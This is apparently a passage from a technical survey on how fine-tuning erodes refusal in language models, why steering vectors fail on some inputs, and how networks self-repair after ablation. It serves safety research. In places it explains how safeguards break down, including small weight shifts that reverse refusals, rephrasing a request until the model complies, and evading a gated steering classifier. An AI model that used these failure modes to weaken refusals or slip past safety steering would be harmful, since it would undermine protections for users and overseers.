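Energy measures how large a change is, and behaviour depends on how sensitive the model is to it. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, approximate the loss of safety after a small weight change δ by

    ½ δᵀFδ

where F, the *Fisher information matrix*, measures how strongly weight changes alter the model's output probabilities on safety data. Suppose δ has length 1 and only 1% of its energy lies in the sensitive subspace, so its component there is 0.1. If the curvature is 1,000 inside the subspace and 0.1 outside, the inside part contributes ½ × 1,000 × 0.01 = 5 and the outside part about 0.05. The 1% causes 99% of the damage.

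A refusal can also depend on a small margin between the scores of refusal words and compliant words. Guo and colleagues followed a harmful prompt through a fine-tuned model and found that the scores of refusal words still rose in the later layers, but those of compliant words rose higher. Replacing the final-layer activation with the one from the model before fine-tuning restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. If the margin is 0.1 in favor of refusal, a shift of 0.2 toward compliance reverses the answer, even if only a small share of the weight change produced that shift.

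Springer and colleagues weighted overlap by curvature. In full fine-tuning, the resulting score mostly distinguished datasets that made models harmful from those that did not, with one clear exception. It worked less well for LoRA.

### When the subspace goes stale

Fine-tuning can also start out orthogonal to the sensitive directions and later move along them. Suppose safety depends only on the weight y, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − xy. At the starting point (0, 0), the gradient is (−1, 0), so training initially moves only x. As x grows, the gradient gains a component along y. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2, so a safety loss of ½λy² is about λt⁴/8.

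This is the fourth-power law that Springer and colleagues prove in general. Their theorem applies only early in training, and only if the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards the sensitive subspace, though they describe the resulting loss of safety as inevitable. They did not measure this bending in real models because doing so required too much computation.

In the example, projecting out y at every step would keep y at exactly zero, but checking orthogonality once at the start would not guarantee this. The projection fails if the sensitive direction rotates. After a rotation of 30 degrees towards x, every further step along x has a component in the new sensitive direction half as long as the step, and the old projection removes none of it.

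Projections built from activations have a similar problem. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) computes one from the aligned model's activations on harmful prompts and uses it throughout fine-tuning. Suppose the update Δ sends an activation h to zero, and changes in earlier layers later turn h into h + e. The layer's output then changes by

    (W + Δ)(h + e) − Wh = We + Δe

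The constraint controls neither term, because e can lie outside the protected inputs.

Sun and colleagues measured how much performance drops when the subspace is stale. With DPO, recomputing the reference gradients every five steps gave Qwen2.5 7B a score of 72.6% on a test of refusing harmful requests and 3.4% on a difficult test of factual questions. With gradients computed only once, the scores were 65.1% and 1.5%, almost the same as without the method (63.6% and 1.6%). Some other scores were less affected, and Kim and colleagues got good results from a basis they never recomputed, so staleness is not always this damaging.

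If a developer recomputes a safety subspace after fine-tuning has weakened refusals, the new activations reflect the weakened model, so the developer still needs examples of the intended behaviour. Fine-tuning the model on those examples may be simpler than recomputing the subspace. In tests by Guo and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate, and fine-tuning on 10 safety examples brought it back to 0%. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

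## Why adding a steering vector works on some inputs and not others

Adding a steering vector moves every activation at the intervention site by the same amount, but the effect on the output varies widely between inputs. In tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, steering shifted the output away from the intended behaviour on about a third of inputs.

### From paired answers to a vector

The usual way to build a steering vector is *contrastive activation addition*. Braun illustrates it with a question about whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week. To get a vector for short-sightedness, the developer runs the model on the question twice, once with the short-sighted answer filled in and once with the other answer. Each time, the developer records the activation at the answer's token in one layer. The steering vector s is the average difference over many such questions:

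    s = average of dᵢ,  where dᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

The steering vector s is the difference between the average positive and average negative activations, so it is the same vector that Mean Projection removes. Steering replaces each activation h with h + λs, where λ sets the strength.

Adding λs to every activation at the site leaves the difference between any two of them unchanged. With λ = 1, it also moves the average of the negative training activations exactly onto the average of the positive ones.

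Neither fact determines where an individual activation ends up. Adding s to hᵢ⁻ misses hᵢ⁺ by s − dᵢ. If all the differences dᵢ have length D and their average cosine with s is c, then s has length cD, and the average squared miss is (1 − c²)D². With an average cosine of 0.5, steering removes on average only a quarter of the squared distance between hᵢ⁻ and hᵢ⁺.

### The same shift with different effects

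Let m be the model's score for the answer that matches the behaviour minus its score for the other answer. For small λ,

    m(h + λs) ≈ m(h) + λ g(h)·s

where g(h) is the gradient of m, which combines the Jacobians of all the later layers. As with ablation, it depends on the activation.

Suppose the later layers multiply two coordinates of the activation, as many MLPs do, to give m = h₁h₂. Adding the steering vector s = (1, 0) to increase m changes it by h₂. This raises m by 2 on an input with h₂ = 2 but lowers it by 1 on an input with h₂ = −1.

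### How often steering backfires

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions about a model's personality and attitudes. The effects varied widely within each dataset, and in several datasets steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

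Part of the variation came from the answer format. On some datasets the vector worked better when the matching answer had the letter A, and on others when it had the letter B, although the training data contained both equally often. The letter corresponds to h₂ in the example above. Balancing the data removes the letter from the vector but doesn't stop later layers from combining the vector with the letter.

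How well a behaviour could be steered depended mostly on the dataset. The rank correlation of steerability between Llama and Qwen was 0.77, and it was 0.59 when the test prompts included instructions that the training prompts lacked. Vectors also tended to transfer less well between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved differently, though the correlation was weak (−0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen). This is a drawback for safety, where steering is often meant to produce behaviour that the model does not normally show.

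Braun investigated the causes on 36 of these datasets, using layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat. Braun computed each vector from 250 pairs of activations and tested it on 500 other questions. The *effect size* is the change in m, and Braun measured reliability by the share of questions on which m falls. A fall in m makes the intended answer less likely but doesn't necessarily change the model's answer.

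*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), the workshop version of the study, reports that with λ = 1, m rose by 1.30 on average, which multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 3.7. But m fell on 33.2% of the questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

### Agreement and separability

Two properties of the training activations predicted reliability. The first is agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences dᵢ and the steering vector. It was 0.48 in the six most steerable datasets and fell steadily to 0.19 in the six least steerable. By the formula above, the vector removes about 23% of the squared distance in the best group and 4% in the worst. Braun's length measurements are consistent with this, since a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector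 in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable.

The second property is separability along the vector. Braun projected the positive and negative activations onto s and calculated

    d′ = |difference between the means| / √(average of the two variances)

For two bell-shaped distributions, about 31% of the activations lie on the wrong side of the midpoint when d′ = 1, compared with about 2% when d′ = 4. The two groups were completely separate in the most steerable datasets and overlapped heavily in the least steerable ones.

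Both properties had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect, the share of inputs that moved the wrong way, and a dataset's overall steerability rank. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour, but notes that this is an inference from correlations.

Low agreement could also have a more harmless cause. Suppose every difference contains the same behaviour component of length 1, plus a component of length 2 for the answer's letter, which points one way for A and the opposite way for B. The letter components cancel in the average, so s contains only the behaviour component, yet each difference has a cosine of only 0.45 with s.

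Braun also trained linear classifiers on the activations. The classifiers separated the positive and negative groups almost completely, even for behaviours where steering worked badly. This is weak evidence that those behaviours have a usable direction, because Braun measured the separation on the training activations, and a linear classifier can nearly always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions.

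### Vectors from different prompts

Better training prompts might produce a better vector. Braun tried seven kinds, using different combinations of a filled-in answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples, and kept the test questions the same.

| Training prompts | Average effect, all datasets | Wrong way, all datasets | Average effect, best six | Wrong way, best six |
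|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1.30 | 33.2% | 2.74 | 17.5% |
| Instruction | 0.91 | 29.2% | 2.12 | 9.5% |
| Examples | 0.79 | 34.7% | 2.34 | 11.7% |
| Answer, instruction | 1.05 | 37.4% | 2.71 | 16.8% |
| Answer, examples | 0.63 | 42.9% | 2.59 | 22.5% |
| Instruction, examples | 0.99 | 29.9% | 3.15 | 10.3% |
| All three | 0.58 | 42.8% | 2.55 | 22.3% |

Braun and colleagues conclude that no kind of prompt is clearly best. A filled-in answer alone gave the largest average effect, but an instruction alone moved the fewest inputs in the wrong direction.

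Vectors for the same behaviour were often very different when they came from different prompts, with cosines ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. They still tended to succeed on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. Two vectors for the same behaviour can therefore perform equally well on average but fail on different inputs.

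This experiment also shows that high agreement among the training differences indicates a stable vector, but not necessarily a reliable one. Instructions made the differences agree much more closely, and for most datasets, vectors computed from only ten pairs were nearly identical, with cosines above 0.95. Steering with these vectors still moved 29% of inputs in the wrong direction. This is probably because every pair contained the same two contrasting instructions, so the agreement reflected the instructions as well as the behaviour.

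### A better average with fewer refusals

Suppose a developer steers a model towards refusing harmful requests, and the model refuses whenever m is above zero. Steering raises m by 2.4 for two thirds of the requests and lowers it by 0.9 for the other third, for an average increase of 1.3. This pattern is much like Braun's overall result. Before steering, m is 0.5 for 810 of the 900 harmful requests and −0.5 for the other 90.

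| Requests | m before | m after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540 | 0.5 | 2.9 | Still refused |
| 270 | 0.5 | −0.4 | No longer refused |
| 60 | −0.5 | 1.9 | Newly refused |
| 30 | −0.5 | −1.4 | Still answered |

The average score rises by 1.3, but the number of refusals falls from 810 to 600. If the 810 requests had started at 2 instead of 0.5, steering would not have reversed any of their refusals. Neither the average effect nor the share of requests that move the wrong way determines how many requests the model refuses. The developer has to look at the final score for each request, especially the lowest scores, because someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rephrasing a request until the model complies.

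### Predicting where steering works

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, April 2026) proposed a test that developers can run before steering. The test applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the activations at an earlier layer, a technique known as the *logit lens*. It measures *linear accessibility*, the share of prompts for which this produces the correct next token. If linear accessibility is high, the concept is already in a form that the output matrix can use.

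Billa tested this on 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia, in five models with up to 8 billion parameters, and measured the effect of steering as the increase in the probability of the target word. The rank correlation between a concept's highest accessibility at any layer and its largest steering effect ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across models. In Gemma 2 2B, steering at the layer with the highest accessibility worked essentially as well as steering at the best layer for four of five broader groups of tasks.

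The correlations across concepts are partly due to concepts with no accessibility and no steering effect. Among concepts with accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but only about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B. The 24 pairs also had matching formats and group sizes. Across the five broader groups, which did not, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Concepts that developers want to steer in practice may be more like those in the broader groups.

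The accuracy of an ordinary linear probe was a poor guide to which layers to steer. In Gemma 2 2B, linear probes were over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. On a task of completing sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer where the probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

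According to Billa, accessibility works because the final readout is nearly linear. When few layers remain, adding s changes the token scores by roughly the output matrix applied to s, whatever the input. This also limits the test's usefulness for assessing safety. Accessibility was zero for roughly the first 70–80% of layers, so Billa's method favours late interventions that directly promote particular words. But Tan and colleagues found that layer 13 of 32 worked best for the behaviours they steered in Llama 2, so accessibility may be a worse guide to behaviours that involve more than producing one word.

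A nonlinear probe helps explain the failures. Billa expects no steering method to work if the probe cannot find the concept, but this is probably too strong, since a probe can miss information that later layers can use. If the probe finds the concept but accessibility is low, the concept is present in a form that a simple steering vector can't use. On geography questions, for example, the nonlinear probe was 100% accurate, compared with 28% for the logit lens. Billa suggests nonlinear methods for such cases but did not test them.

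The second measure, *perturbation sensitivity*, estimates how much later layers amplify small random changes:

    average of ‖f(h + αε) − f(h)‖ / α

Here f is the rest of the model up to the token scores, ε is a random direction, and α is 1% of the activation's length. Billa averages over ten directions. Across the layers of Gemma 2 2B, steering was weaker where sensitivity was higher, with correlations between −0.73 and −0.99. However, sensitivity mostly decreases in later layers, where steering works better anyway. It is also measured with random directions, and the model may respond differently to the steering vector.

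Billa then sorted the prompts on which steering had failed to produce the target word into four types.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | What characterises it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation has a negative coordinate along the steering vector |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | All measured features match successful prompts; the correct word ranks second to fifth |
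| Chaotic regime | 10–27% | High sensitivity, and an activation far from the average |
| Low engagement | About 10% | Very low sensitivity and a small coordinate along the vector |

The ranges cover three groups of tasks, and the clusters were only moderately distinct. Billa attributes the first type to gaps in the model's knowledge. In safety applications, though, inputs with a negative coordinate are often the ones that need steering. The second type is the biggest obstacle to predicting failures, because none of the measurements distinguish these prompts from successful ones.

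Steering can fail even when accessibility is high. For odd and even numbers in Gemma 2 2B, accessibility reached 0.27, but steering had almost no effect. When Billa applied the output matrix to the steering vector, more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than the target word "odd".

### Evidence from newer models

The percentages of inputs that moved the wrong way were measured on Llama 2 7B Chat (2023) and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat (2024). Current models are far more capable, so these percentages should not be applied to them.

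The limited evidence on newer or larger models is mixed. In the Pythia family, Billa found that the number of concepts with accessibility above 0.1 rose from 5 to 9 out of 23 as the models grew from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa also cites Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), who found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and showed that these directions affect its behaviour. This shows that steering can work in a much more capable model, but not that it works on every input.

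A 2026 forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes the opposite trend in Gemma 3. Its author tried to make the models say that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two more questions, tested on the three smaller models, showed a similar trend. This is weak evidence, since the vectors came from very little data and overriding a well-known fact may be unusually hard. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly.

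### Making the shift depend on the input

One response is to steer only when an input needs it. Some earlier methods switch steering on or off according to the input, and others adjust its strength. AlphaSteer learns a linear map from the activation to the shift. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, instead add a gate that can scale any existing steering method. For a steering vector, their formula becomes

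    h′ = h + λ p(h) s

where p(h) is a number between 0 and 1, computed separately for each token and layer. It comes from a logistic classifier trained to distinguish undesired examples, such as toxic sentences, from a *control set* of neutral ones. Nobody knows exactly which tokens make a sentence toxic, so the classifier trains on the average activation of each sentence, although the model applies it to individual tokens.

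The gate needs about 4,100 parameters per layer in a model with 4,096 dimensions, compared with about 17 million for a full linear map. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that it reduced toxicity more than AlphaSteer and two other input-dependent methods while preserving more of the model's general performance. When they trained the gate and the steering function together without a penalty for changing the control examples, the gate moved close to 1 everywhere, which amounts to ordinary steering.

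The gated shift always points along s and is never longer than λs, so the original guarantee becomes an upper limit. In return, neutral inputs barely move, though they still move slightly because a logistic function never reaches zero. For example, a classifier score of −5 gives a gate of about 0.007.

Gating a steering vector can change the differences between activations, and can even merge two activations at the intervention site, which an ordinary steering vector never does. Suppose s has length 1, λ = 10, and the gate is 1/(1 + eˣ), where x is the coordinate along s. The gate is stronger for negative x, and steering moves x to x + 10/(1 + eˣ). Activations at x = 0 and x = 4.93 both move to about 5, so if they agree in every other coordinate, the later layers can no longer distinguish them.

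The gate also gives an attacker another target, because a harmful request that the classifier mistakes for a neutral one receives almost no steering. A constant shift doesn't have this weakness, since it is applied however the request is phrased.

A gate controls how strongly to steer, but not whether steering helps. In the refusal example, all 900 requests were harmful, so a gate with a perfect detector would apply the full vector to all of them, and refusals would still fall to 600. A fix would have to change the vector's direction for the 270 requests that the vector pushes the wrong way. The gradient g(h) would identify those requests, but only for shifts small enough that the linear approximation holds.

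## How networks respond when a component is removed

When a developer removes one component of a network, such as an attention head, the later components receive different input and so produce different output. This change often makes up for part of the removed component's effect. Researchers call this *self-repair*.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair by comparing an attention head's *direct effect* with how far the score of the correct next token falls when the head is ablated. The direct effect is how much the head's own output adds to that score. If the head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, later computation has restored 0.3.

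### Why "removed" does not mean "no longer used"

The standard example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, three heads copy that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Mary" scores 2.57 higher than "John", and that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Ablating the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

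Someone who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the model hardly uses the three heads. A developer who ablated them to stop the model from using the name would be wrong to think this had worked, because the model still has access to the name and uses it, even though the heads now contribute nothing.

Measurements on the intact model may not reveal the backup. Suppose the output is

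    p + ReLU(b − 2p)

where p is the main component and b the backup, both equal to 1. The ReLU gives zero, so the output is 1. Ablating b changes nothing, and neither does a small change in b. Ablating p leaves ReLU(1), so the output is still 1. Only ablating both brings it to 0. In the intact model, b looks exactly like a component that nothing reads. Gong and colleagues prove that this can happen for any score based on a component's activation, its derivative and the effect of ablating it alone.

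The paper's own method ablates each head twice, once with the main heads in place and once with them removed, and ranks the heads by how much larger the effect is in the second case. It identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed on the intact model. But it requires knowing which main heads to remove. Removing other sets of three heads that caused similar damage lowered the AUROC to about 0.40.

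### The Hydra effect and two of its causes

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that later layers of a language model can compensate when an earlier attention layer is disabled. The experiments replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with its output on other prompts. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the correct answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, so dropout, an earlier explanation for such compensation, cannot be the cause here.

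Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models when they removed single attention heads on ordinary training text. For the same head, how much of its effect was restored varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the restored amount exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the self-repair to two causes.

One is normalisation, which scales up what remains when an ablation shortens the activation, as in the earlier example with (3, 4). If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and no other component responds, then

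    change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the old score is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in length offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers.

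The other cause is neurons that counteract an earlier component's effect. Suppose a head adds x to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. A few such neurons often accounted for much of the self-repair, but different prompts involved different neurons. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single, simple explanation.

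### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation only compares a network with and without a component. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) instead varied the component's signal gradually.

Their task is to judge whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the fact it asserts, and the *margin* is the score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. In each of four models, they identified one or two neurons, the *core*, that contribute heavily to the verdict. They then set the core to a *dose* λ:

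    activation = midpoint of the pair + λ × (own value − partner's value) / 2

Suppose a core neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. For the true statement, a dose of +1 gives 5, the clean value. A dose of 0 gives 3, which removes the difference between true and false. A dose of −1 gives 1, which inverts the signal.

At each dose, they measured what a later unit, such as a neuron, contributes to the margin. They replaced the unit's activation with the one it has on the partner statement under the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution supports the correct answer and a negative one opposes it. They propose that the contribution follows an *affine law*, meaning a straight line:

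    contribution = own + slope × λ

"Own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal. For a unit with own = 1 and slope = −2, the law gives:

| Dose | Core's signal | Unit's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Clean | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| 0 | Removed | 1 |
| −1 | Inverted | 1 + 2 = 3 |

This unit always pushes against the core's signal, which helps the correct answer when the signal points to the wrong one. In an ordinary ablation experiment, the unit would therefore appear to switch from opposing the correct answer to supporting it once the core was removed. A dose of +½ distinguishes this behavior from a real switch. The line predicts a contribution of 0 at that dose, whereas a unit that switches on only when the signal is nearly gone would still contribute −1.

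### What the dose study found

In the table of main results, the core's share is the percentage by which inverting the core reduced the margin, summed over true and false statements. Inverting the signal moves the core twice as far as removing the signal does, so removal alone would probably reduce the margin by about half as much.

| Model | Core neurons | Core's share | Later units with a reliable slope | Held-out R² |
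|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 52.7% | 18 of 20 | 0.91 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 53.9% | 17 of 22 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 54.9% | 14 of 16 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 56.6% | 19 of 23 | 0.65 |

Ahmad and colleagues count 68 of the 81 later units as following the law. Of these, 52 have a negative slope (*counterweights*) and 16 have a positive slope (*relays*, which pass on the core's signal). The researchers had chosen units whose weights promote or suppress words like "true" and "fake", so these proportions don't describe the network as a whole. Their statistical test also required only that the slope differ from zero, so a unit could pass without responding linearly.

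The last column gives the evidence for the line. The lines, fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1, explained 65% to 91% of the variance when the models were run at +½ and −½. This is good for such a simple formula, but a quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the responses at the new doses considerably better. The response is smooth and close to linear, with a small but measurable curvature.

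Beyond a dose of −1, the responses of most units leveled off, and only ten of the 68 stayed on their lines. The study therefore supports the law only in the range between a statement's own signal and its partner's.

The more closely a unit's input weights aligned with the core's output vector, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Before ablating anything, a developer could use this alignment to help find the units that will respond, but not to predict whether a unit will oppose or reinforce the core.

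### Released or recruited

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the compensating parts of the network already oppose the core in the intact model. Removing the core's signal releases this opposition without recruiting anything new. In Gemma, for example, one neuron in layer 38 lowers the summed margin by 2.1 in the intact model and raises it by 1.1 when the core is inverted. The models' base versions, from before instruction tuning, respond the same way.

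In the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could respond to the core followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier work had labelled five of them as backups. The head with by far the steepest slope was already known to suppress whichever name the model is about to predict.

Ahmad and colleagues estimate that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the change in a unit's contribution, and at most 0.6% for doses between +1 and −1. A change of scale also cannot turn a negative contribution into a positive one. Their estimate is much lower than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but the two figures measure different things. The 30% is a share of a whole head's direct effect after an ablation that usually shortened the activation. The 4.5% comes from a single neuron at a dose of −7, which inverted and amplified the core's signal and lengthened the activation.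 Ahmad and colleagues accept that experiments that delete a component must still control for normalisation.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) partly tested the idea of release in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They ablated ten name-copying heads in GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the network restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Heads that normally suppress the name accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing it less. The net response of all other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51, and normalisation supplied most of the rest. When they ablated 20 or more heads, the other components restored at least twice as much as the suppressing heads.

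This result favours recruitment only at first sight, because the other components could also have negative slopes, and the experiment did not vary the signal gradually, so it cannot rule that out. The words "released" and "recruited" are also less different than they sound. A unit with own = 1 and slope = −1 follows the law exactly, but it looks like a dormant backup because it contributes 0 in the clean model and 1 when the signal is gone.

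In practice, a small dose reveals the linear unit but not the ReLU backup. The linear unit already contributes 0.5 at a dose of +½, whereas the ReLU backup stays at exactly zero when p is halved and becomes active only when p falls further. Ahmad and colleagues say that their results do not rule out components that behave like the ReLU backup.

Self-repair also varies with model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues compared Pythia models after ablations that removed the same direct contribution of 0.5 to the margin. The 410-million-parameter model made up for all of it, but the margin in the 12-billion-parameter model still fell by about 0.38. Individual backup heads still helped in the larger model, but their net effect was small. A small model is therefore a poor guide to how much of a behaviour will survive the same kind of ablation in a larger one.

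### Where ordinary ablations land

The dose formula also works in reverse. Setting the core to any value v amounts to choosing the dose

    λ = 2 × (v − midpoint) / (own value − partner's value)

In the example with values of 5 and 1, *zero ablation* sets the neuron to 0, which gives the true statement a dose of 2 × (0 − 3) / 4 = −1.5. This inverts the signal and pushes it past any value the pair produces. For the false statement, whose own value is 1, the dose is +1.5, so the ablation makes the signal for "false" stronger than it was in the clean model.

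*Mean ablation* sets the neuron to its average over a dataset, which is close to a dose of 0 for a typical pair in a balanced dataset. But if another pair has values 4.2 and 3.8 and the average is 3, the true statement receives a dose of −5. In the actual data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1. On the name-copying task, it put 8% of pairs outside the range from −1 to +1 for one core head and 40% for the other. Taking the value from a random statement is no safer. A statement of the same kind gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, and one of the opposite kind gives a dose near −1.

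The same arithmetic applies to the projections in earlier sections. If harmful prompts have a coordinate of 5 along v and harmless ones a coordinate of 1, directional ablation moves both to 0, which is lower than either. LEACE instead moves the part it erases to its average, which is nearer the midpoint between the two coordinates but can still be far from it for a particular pair of prompts. In both cases, the theorem guarantees the exact coordinate but does not establish whether the later layers have ever received such an activation.

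Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can create combinations of activations that no input would produce, and that models never trained to handle them may behave erratically. Some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of this. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation factor fixed during the experiment.

To predict the effect of a removal, a developer can measure the response at several doses and rely on the fitted line only within that range. For the unit with own = 1 and slope = −2, the line predicts a contribution of 4 at a dose of −1.5, but a real unit's contribution may level off well before that dose.

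The measurements would also have to cover the behaviour in question. The dose study covers single-token true-or-false verdicts that the models already got right, and one name-copying task in a much smaller model. Ahmad and colleagues did not test whether the same law explains why behaviour partly recovers after someone removes refusals or tries to make a model unlearn something.

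## Why linear interventions often work better than the theorems require

A single projection sometimes changes a complex behaviour cleanly, although no theorem about the projection implies that it will. In the best-known case, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that one direction largely governed refusal in the chat models they studied. Networks may be more linear than they have to be, or the successes may partly reflect how researchers find and test them.

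### Linear maps in and out of the residual stream

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that the linear maps through which components read from and write to the residual stream force features into fixed subspaces. Their *Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem* assumes that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, that the same weights apply at every token position, and that a linear map W reads the feature. W can be the model's output matrix or the matrix through which an attention head copies information. The feature must also occur in several contexts, and there must be one vector φ such that, in every context c,

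    φᵀ W h(c) = g(value of the feature in c)

for some function g. To prove the theorem, let w = Wᵀφ, so that the left side becomes w·h(c). Two contexts with the same feature value then have the same inner product with w, and their activations can differ only in directions orthogonal to w. The vector w is the same for all contexts.

This conclusion mostly restates the assumption, because a feature that one vector recovers in every context is linear by definition. The architecture gives a reason to expect the assumption to hold, but only for information on its way to the output.

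Saurez and colleagues also conclude that the subspace contains all the information about the feature, but this does not follow. Suppose the feature z is 1 or −1 and the activation is (z, z). The vector w = (1, 0) reads z perfectly, but ablating w leaves (0, z), and a component that reads the second coordinate still receives the feature. The theorem therefore helps explain why adding w changes what one reader receives, but not why ablating w would remove the feature from the network.

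The theorem doesn't cover features that only a nonlinear computation can read. For example, an MLP can use the sign of x₁x₂ in the earlier four-point example, although no linear map recovers it. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features that work through attention scores may not have an invariant subspace either. Their assumptions also leave out the normalisation before the output matrix.

One test of the theory used a two-layer transformer trained to divide numbers modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the linear output layer. In earlier work, transformers trained on modular arithmetic had arranged the numbers in a circle. The new model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe reached only about 20% in runs where no circle formed (chance is about 1%). In other runs the circle formed and the probe succeeded. A nonlinear output layer therefore allows other arrangements but doesn't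 prevent the linearly readable one.

They also tested whether a direction carries over to new wordings by comparing activations for names such as "France" with activations for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In 86–98% of Llama 3 8B's attention heads, depending on the dataset, names were on average more similar to descriptions of their own class than to those of other classes. When only the names were used as a classifier, the best head correctly identified 83% of descriptions of five countries and 52% of sentences expressing six emotions. Picking the best of 1,024 heads inflates any method's accuracy, so the share of heads is the better evidence.

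### What training favours

Jiang and colleagues offer an explanation based on training. In their simplified model, the text so far determines the values of some concepts and leaves others open, and the next token determines the value of every concept. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but leaves gender open, so the next token could be "king" or "queen". A token's score is the inner product f·g of a context vector f and a token vector g, as in the work of Park and colleagues.

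The paper's first theorem assumes that, in each context that leaves gender open, the learned odds of the female word over the male word are the same for every male/female word pair. This holds, for example, if the concepts are independent. The log-odds equal f·Δ, where f is the context vector and Δ is the difference between the two token vectors. The differences for "king"/"queen" and "man"/"woman" therefore have the same inner product with every such f, and so the same projection onto the space that these context vectors span.

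The second theorem drops this assumption and considers contexts that settle the concept. Let f₁ be the vector of a context where the concept is on and f₀ that of one where it is off. For each pair of tokens, training reduces

    exp(−Δ·f₁) + exp(Δ·f₀)

With f₁ = (1, 0) and f₀ = (0, −1), this is exp(−Δ₁) + exp(−Δ₂). Under gradient descent with very small steps, a coordinate that starts at a reaches ln(t + eᵃ) after training time t. Suppose the differences for two word pairs start at (3, 0) and (0, 3), which are orthogonal. At t = 10 they are (3.40, 2.40) and (2.40, 3.40), with a cosine of 0.94. At t = 100 the cosine is 0.999. The smaller coordinate always grows faster, so the starting point matters less over time. Jiang and colleagues prove that the differences become parallel for any two distinct, fixed context vectors.

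Jiang and colleagues do not consider this effect specific to one architecture, but their model has a built-in linear readout because it computes probabilities from f·g. The experiment that used an MLP output layer removed that readout, so it is not a counterexample to their theorem. The theorem is also limited because real training changes the context vectors too, and because it concerns concepts that a single token determines, whereas refusal extends over a whole answer.

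### How close to linear trained networks are

If the later layers were exactly linear over the range of natural activations, a steering vector would change the final activation in the same way for every input within that range. Measurements from 2026 show that some layers are nearly linear and others are not.

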